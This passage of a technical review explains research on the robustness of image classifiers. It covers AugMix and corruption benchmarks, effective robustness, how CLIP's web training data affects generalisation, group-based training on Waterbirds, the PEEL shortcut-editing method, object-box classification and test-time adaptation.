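2. It averages the three copies pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to one.
3. It averages the result with the original photograph, again using a random weight.
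4. It repeats the first three steps to make a second mixed picture.
5. It adjusts the network so that the original gets the right label and all three pictures get similar probabilities.

If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the three chains of operations, the mixed picture is

$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x)$$

With $m=0.4$ and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original makes up 40% of the final picture, and the altered copies contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. Mixing matters because a long chain of operations can quickly make a picture unrecognisable.

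For step 5, let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the network's probabilities for the original and the two mixed pictures, and let $M$ be their average. The penalty for disagreement is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JS}=\tfrac13\left(\text{KL}[p_0\|M]+\text{KL}[p_1\|M]+\text{KL}[p_2\|M]\right),\qquad \text{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{M_k}$$

Suppose there are only two classes, and the network gives "dog" 90% on the original, 90% on one mixed picture and 30% on the other. The average is 70% and the penalty is about 0.19. The penalty would be zero if all three were 90%.

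Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that resembles a corruption in ImageNet-C by design, including changes of contrast and brightness, and they used no noise or blur. They also measured what each part contributes, using a small network and a version of the corruption test made from CIFAR-10:

| Training | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% |
| One random chain of operations per picture | 17.0% |
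| Random chain and disagreement penalty | 14.7% |
| Mixing, no penalty | 13.1% |
| Mixing and penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Most of the gain therefore comes from varied alterations alone. On ImageNet, AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and its average flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2% to 37.4% of AlexNet's. The network's error on ordinary photographs also fell slightly, from 23.9% to 22.4%. The mCE gain is about a third smaller when measured against the ordinary ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich had tested earlier, which scored 76.7%.

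### Damage that resembles the training pictures

A robustness test may be unfair even if training excludes the corruptions used in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that overlaying several shifted copies of a picture has an effect much like motion blur. In their first experiment, networks trained on such overlays did much better on motion blur, although none had been trained on it.

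They then measured the resemblance. For an alteration $t$, they recorded how much it changes the numbers in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, averaged over many pictures. Call this average change $F(t)$. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is

$$d=\min_{a}\left\|F(a)-\overline{F(c)}\right\|$$

where $a$ runs over 100,000 random alterations from the method and $\overline{F(c)}$ is the average for the corruption. The formula takes the closest alteration because a network needs few relevant examples. In one test, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise.

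Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine operations. The rankings by distance and by error had a correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions, but not for brightness.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. To find out, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C by this kind of measure. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 makes about as many errors on the new set (57.7%) as on ImageNet-C (58.1%). The table gives the reduction in error from each kind of training:

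| Training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (alterations chosen by a search) | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures repainted in other styles) | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix together | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

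Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on Mintun and colleagues' new set of corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian almost none. AugMix's gain varies by corruption. It cut the error on one kind of noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, but on "inverse sparkles" only from 76.7% to 76.4%. Mintun and colleagues fixed the new set before they looked at these results, so they did not choose corruptions because these methods failed on them. Five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation did about as well on the new set as on ImageNet-C, or better, which suggests that the new set is not simply harder.

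Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, found the same pattern with single corruptions. Their score was a network's accuracy on altered pictures divided by its accuracy on the originals. With Gaussian noise, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 0.81 and one trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 0.99. Training on defocus blur raised the score on motion blur from 0.74 to 0.94. However, a network trained on nine other kinds of change, but not on Gaussian noise, scored only 0.83 with Gaussian noise.

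This seems to contradict the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in which training on salt-and-pepper noise did not help with uniform noise. The strength of the noise may explain the difference. Laugros and colleagues stopped increasing a change once it noticeably hindered people, and their ordinary network still kept most of its accuracy.

One study concluded that robustness to adversarial perturbations and robustness to common image changes are independent, because adversarial training left the average score over ten common changes at about 0.85. But that average combines large gains and losses. One adversarially trained network's score rose from 0.81 to 0.96 on Gaussian noise and fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on low contrast. Ford and colleagues found much the same trade-off after training on noise.

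*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls augmentation a dominant approach to corruption robustness, though its own method works on parts of the trained network instead. The paper found that features robust to noise or fog become scarcer in deeper layers.

### Effective robustness

A remedy can raise accuracy on altered pictures merely by producing a better classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to subtract that effect. They plotted the accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet networks on the standard test against their accuracy on a new set of photographs. The points lay close to a line (after a rescaling of both axes), so accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy on the new photographs. If $\beta$ is that prediction, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

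$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose ordinary networks that score 80% on the standard test typically score 68% on the new photographs, and those that score 90% typically score 80%. A model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of +7 points. A model that scores 90% and 76% does better on the new photographs, but its effective robustness is −4 points because ordinary networks with the same standard test score typically get 80%.

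A remedy can also raise effective robustness while making a model worse. For example, it might lower a network's accuracy from 80% to 70% on the original test and from 68% to 60% on the new photographs. If ordinary networks that score 70% on the original test typically score 56% on the new photographs, effective robustness rises from 0 to +4 points, even though the network's accuracy there has fallen by 8 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in accuracy on the new photographs, which they call relative robustness.

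One study tested 204 models, 86 of which included a remedy, on new photographs. These included ObjectNet, video frames, and ImageNetV2, a set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Few remedies helped. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to simulated corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial perturbations. Adversarially trained networks were steadier across nearby video frames but less accurate. They gained an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on the worst nearby frame, but the ResNet-50 versions had a relative robustness of −8.5 points.

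Work by Mintun and colleagues suggests a reason for the weak link. Training on noise and blur helps with pictures that look noisy or blurred, but ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in subtler ways, such as which photographs its makers picked. The low correlation shows that an average over many corruptions is a poor measure of general robustness, and Baek's studio photographs suggest the same for camera settings. The correlation doesn't show that training on simulated fog is useless in real fog, because none of the photographs it is based on isolate real fog.

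DeepAugment combined with AugMix was the one clear exception among the augmentation methods. It had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes.

Training on far more data was the only approach that helped on several sets of natural photographs, and the gains were small. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so a large training set alone was not enough. Removing up to 31 of every 32 ImageNet training images made networks less accurate but left their effective robustness unchanged.

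### Training on web images

CLIP appeared the year after that study. On ObjectNet, its best version was more than twice as accurate as an ImageNet-trained network that matched it on standard ImageNet images. One objection is that CLIP's training images, collected from the web, may include pictures very like the test pictures.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by retraining CLIP. They started with 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet's training set. For each picture in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing. The remaining collection was no closer to the test drawings than ImageNet is.

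Removing 8.3 million close matches lowered accuracy on the drawings from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same standard accuracy would score about 14%, so about 31 points of effective robustness remain.

But the deletion left many other drawings in the training set. A model trained on drawings of cats and photographs of dogs may recognise a drawing of a dog fairly easily. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, followed this up by labelling 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and training a classifier to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the 200 million images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet images. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of a collection from which the 2023 study had removed close matches to six test sets.

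They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost certainly natural photographs, and it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training creates an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation. That fairly describes the drawings test. It may not matter much to a user, since a model that has seen drawings does recognise them. But it matters for predicting failures, because it implies that web training protects mainly against kinds of picture that are common on the web. LAION-C raises the same concern about the familiar noise and blur in ImageNet-C.

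Training on varied images still seems to help with kinds of image missing from the training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures, some of which left out the test style entirely or included it for only some classes. Models trained on diverse styles generalised better than those trained on natural photographs alone.

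Newer CLIP-type models have kept much of the advantage. In 2025, Janouskova and colleagues compared one of them, SigLIP2, with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The two were almost equal on ImageNet itself, with 82.1% for SigLIP2 and 82.4% for ConvNeXt. But SigLIP2 scored far higher on ImageNet-R (85.6% against 33.9%) and on ImageNet-A (60.9% against 10.4%), a set of photographs chosen because ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s get them wrong. Some of these gaps reflect SigLIP2's much greater size, and the way ImageNet-A was selected puts networks like ConvNeXt at a disadvantage. However, SigLIP2 also lost less accuracy between common and rare backgrounds on CounterAnimal, which was designed around CLIP's weaknesses. It lost 9.5 points, compared with 13.0 for ConvNeXt with its usual central crop.

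Training on web data does not prevent a model from picking up new shortcuts later. *Peel, Don't Whack* trained a CLIP model further on pictures with misleading backgrounds and watermarks, and the model then relied on these cues in the same pattern as an ImageNet-trained network.

### Waterbirds and group-based training

If developers know which shortcut to expect, they can train against it directly. The usual test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its pictures show cut-out birds pasted onto land or water scenes, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land. Bird and background define four groups, and the main score is accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, usually waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

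Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so rare groups count for little. If 95 pictures have a loss of 0.1 and five waterbirds on land have a loss of 2, the average is only 0.195. The method that Sagawa and colleagues proposed, called GroupDRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's settings, $n_g$ is the number of pictures in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one picture. In the example, training would focus on reducing the loss of 2.

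GroupDRO requires a background label for every training picture. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this by training one network, then training a second with more weight on the pictures the first misclassified. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Both still use some pictures with group labels. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 74.1% with ordinary training, 80.6% with JTT, 86.3% with GroupDRO and 92.2% with DFR.

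DFR's success suggests that the network had already learned to recognise the birds, but that its last layer weighted the features badly. *Peel, Don't Whack* also trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts, each of which indicated the correct label 95% of the time. This network, by contrast, had apparently never learned what cats and dogs look like. Refitting only its last layer left worst-group accuracy at 19.0%, while retraining the whole network against the shortcuts reached 71.3%. GroupDRO reached only 34.4% and JTT 0.2%, because the training set had almost no pictures in which all the shortcuts were wrong.

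### What happens when one shortcut goes

Real pictures often contain several shortcuts, and developers may know of only one. *Peel, Don't Whack* studied this with a version of Waterbirds that has two shortcuts. The background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures, and a faint "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark matches the bird in 90%. "Covering" a shortcut means editing the training pictures so that the shortcut becomes random, for instance by swapping backgrounds regardless of the bird.

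Covering the watermark reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on test pictures where the bird is intact and the watermark matches the label but the background does not. Covering the background similarly reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark does not match the label.

A simple model explains both drops. It assumes two equally common classes and a linear classifier that receives the object and each shortcut as separate numbers, all independent of one another for a given label. As with the cow on sand, the classifier adds up the log-odds. A background that is right 95% of the time counts for ln 19, or 2.9, and a watermark that is right 90% of the time for ln 9, or 2.2. Suppose the bird itself counts for 2.0. The score in favour of the right label is then:

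| Covered in training | Both shortcuts agree | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 | −3.1 |
| Watermark | 4.9 | −0.9 | 4.9 | −0.9 |
| Background | 4.2 | 4.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A negative score means the wrong label. With nothing covered, the watermark and the bird together outweigh a misleading background. Once the watermark no longer counts, the bird alone is not enough to outweigh it. The background then decides more labels, even though the classifier gives it no more weight than before, because the watermark, which helped only by accident, no longer offsets it.

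*Peel, Don't Whack* proves in its first theorem that this addition rule holds for every group, both for logistic regression with unlimited data and for the max-margin classifier (which measures the strength of clues differently). It follows that covering another shortcut never makes the worst group worse, although it can make a particular group worse, and that covering can stop once the object outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. The measurements fit the first of these results: worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8% with the watermark covered, to 93.4% with the background covered, and to 98.2% with both covered. The drop from 91.9% to 86.2% therefore does not justify leaving the watermark uncovered, but it is a reason to check every group.

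The rule also correctly predicted the sign of 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy in the network trained on cats and dogs. It wrongly predicted no change for groups whose misleading shortcuts had all been covered. Their accuracy fell by an average of 8.5 points, probably because other shortcuts had been helping the network classify pictures in which the animal was unclear. The theorem assumes that every training picture is edited. In separate simulations with logistic regression on artificial data, editing only half of the training examples produced 35% of the predicted losses.

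Another theorem deals with bad edits. An image generator that replaces a background may also alter the bird, so that the network learns a wrong label from the picture. If the object clue is nearly perfect, the theory allows up to 10% of such edits when only the background is covered and 50% when both shortcuts are. In practice, with only the background covered, 5% cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Correcting for the rarity of one class lowers the limits to 3% and 21%, which fits the data better, but the correction was derived after the original prediction had failed. In the max-margin case, a single bad edit can make the classifier ignore the object completely, provided the uncovered shortcuts are right in every training picture.

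The practical method, PEEL, lists candidate edits and measures how much each one changes the network's scores compared with harmless edits such as mirroring. An audit of a small random sample then removes any kind of edit that alters the object too often, and the network is retrained on the remaining edits. Measuring scores matters because counting label flips can miss a shortcut when other shortcuts support the same label. With eight shortcuts in each picture, changing one seldom flipped the predicted label, and a test based on flips found none of them in three of five runs.

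*Peel, Don't Whack* also proves an upper limit on the error under the edits tested, for any kind of network. The limit holds only if whether an edit is accepted does not depend on what the picture shows, and it does not cover shortcuts outside the list. On Waterbirds pictures, the limit was about 8 to 9%, while the measured error was under 2%.

Worst-group accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the edits:

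| Training | Waterbirds with watermark | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| DFR | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 98.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | not possible |
| PEEL, generated edits | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

UrbanCars pairs each type of car with a background and a nearby object, and CelebA consists of faces labelled by hair colour, with gender as the shortcut. Exact edits are possible only when a test's makers assembled its pictures from parts, and these edits make the same change that the test measures. A developer with ordinary photographs would have to use generated edits, and only 14% to 43% of those that passed the automatic check actually changed the background to the other type.

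### Judging the object separately

All of these methods try to stop a network from using context. The method that Janouskova and colleagues developed keeps context but limits its influence. A detector first draws boxes around anything that looks like an object and gives each box a score $w$ for how object-like it is. A classifier labels every box and also the full picture. The program picks the box with the highest product of $w$ and the classifier's confidence $p$, and uses that box's label if

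$$w_{\text{box}}\,p_{\text{box}}>w_{\max}\,p_{\text{full}}$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the highest score of any box. Otherwise it uses the label for the full picture. If there is only one box, the more confident answer wins. That is how the method handles the apple that CLIP took for a tennis ball: 99% for "apple" in the box beats 89% for "tennis ball" in the full picture.

The table shows the results for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Hard ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet classes with especially strong links between object and background.

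| Test set | Full picture | Central crop | Object box only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| CounterAnimal, rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 25.6% |

Classifiers like this one normally receive a central crop of the picture. On ObjectNet and on rare backgrounds, that crop alone provides most of the large gains over the full picture that Janouskova and colleagues emphasise. The combined method adds a further 0.3 points on ObjectNet and 1.0 on rare backgrounds. The gain of about 12 points on ImageNet-A is much better evidence that finding the object first helps.

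Keeping context also lowers accuracy when the context is misleading. Spawrious is a set of generated dog pictures in which each breed's background changes between training and testing. ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on the full pictures, 94.3% on boxes after further training on boxes, and 83.0% when the program combined the two. On photographs of fungi, where the surroundings help to identify the species, using boxes alone lowered the score by 2.6 points, while the combination raised it by 0.6.

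The method depends on finding the right object. On Hard ImageNet, accuracy improved when the detector received the true label as a hint, which a real user would not have. An earlier version of the work used such hints in all its ImageNet tests. In that version, Janouskova and colleagues also reported that their approach raised the accuracy of BioCLIP, a model for biological images, from 19% to 38% on fungi, but the 2025 version reports only a slight gain.

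### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation changes a trained network while it is in use, without any labels. One form relies on batch normalisation, a step in many networks that subtracts the average from each filter's responses and divides by their spread. These values normally come from the training images. They no longer fit when the images are taken in fog, so this method recomputes them from the incoming images. Mintun and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Schneider and colleagues showing that this reduces errors on corrupted images.

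Suppose a filter for stripes outputs 5 for zebras and 1 for other animals, and a quarter of the training pictures show zebras. The average output is 2 and the spread (standard deviation) is 1.73, so a zebra's normalized output is (5 − 2)/1.73 = 1.73. If fog halves every output, a zebra gives 2.5, which normalizes to 0.29 with the old average and spread. With the average and spread of the foggy pictures, 1 and 0.87, it normalizes to 1.73 again.

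The same arithmetic shows how the method can fail. If a camera at a waterhole sends a batch of only zebras, the new average is 2.5 and every zebra gets zero, so the correction removes the signal that identifies them. A batch of a few pictures also gives unreliable averages, and a batch that mixes foggy and clear pictures gives averages that suit neither.

Entropy minimisation, another form of adaptation, adjusts the network to make its predictions on the new pictures more confident. This helps if most of the predictions are already right, but if they are wrong, it makes the network more confident in its errors. A network that labelled every picture "dog" with complete certainty would satisfy the objective perfectly.

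Adaptation can easily undo a halving of every response, but it cannot restore detail that an overexposed photograph has lost. This probably explains why it could not compensate for bad exposures when Im and colleagues tried it on CLIP.
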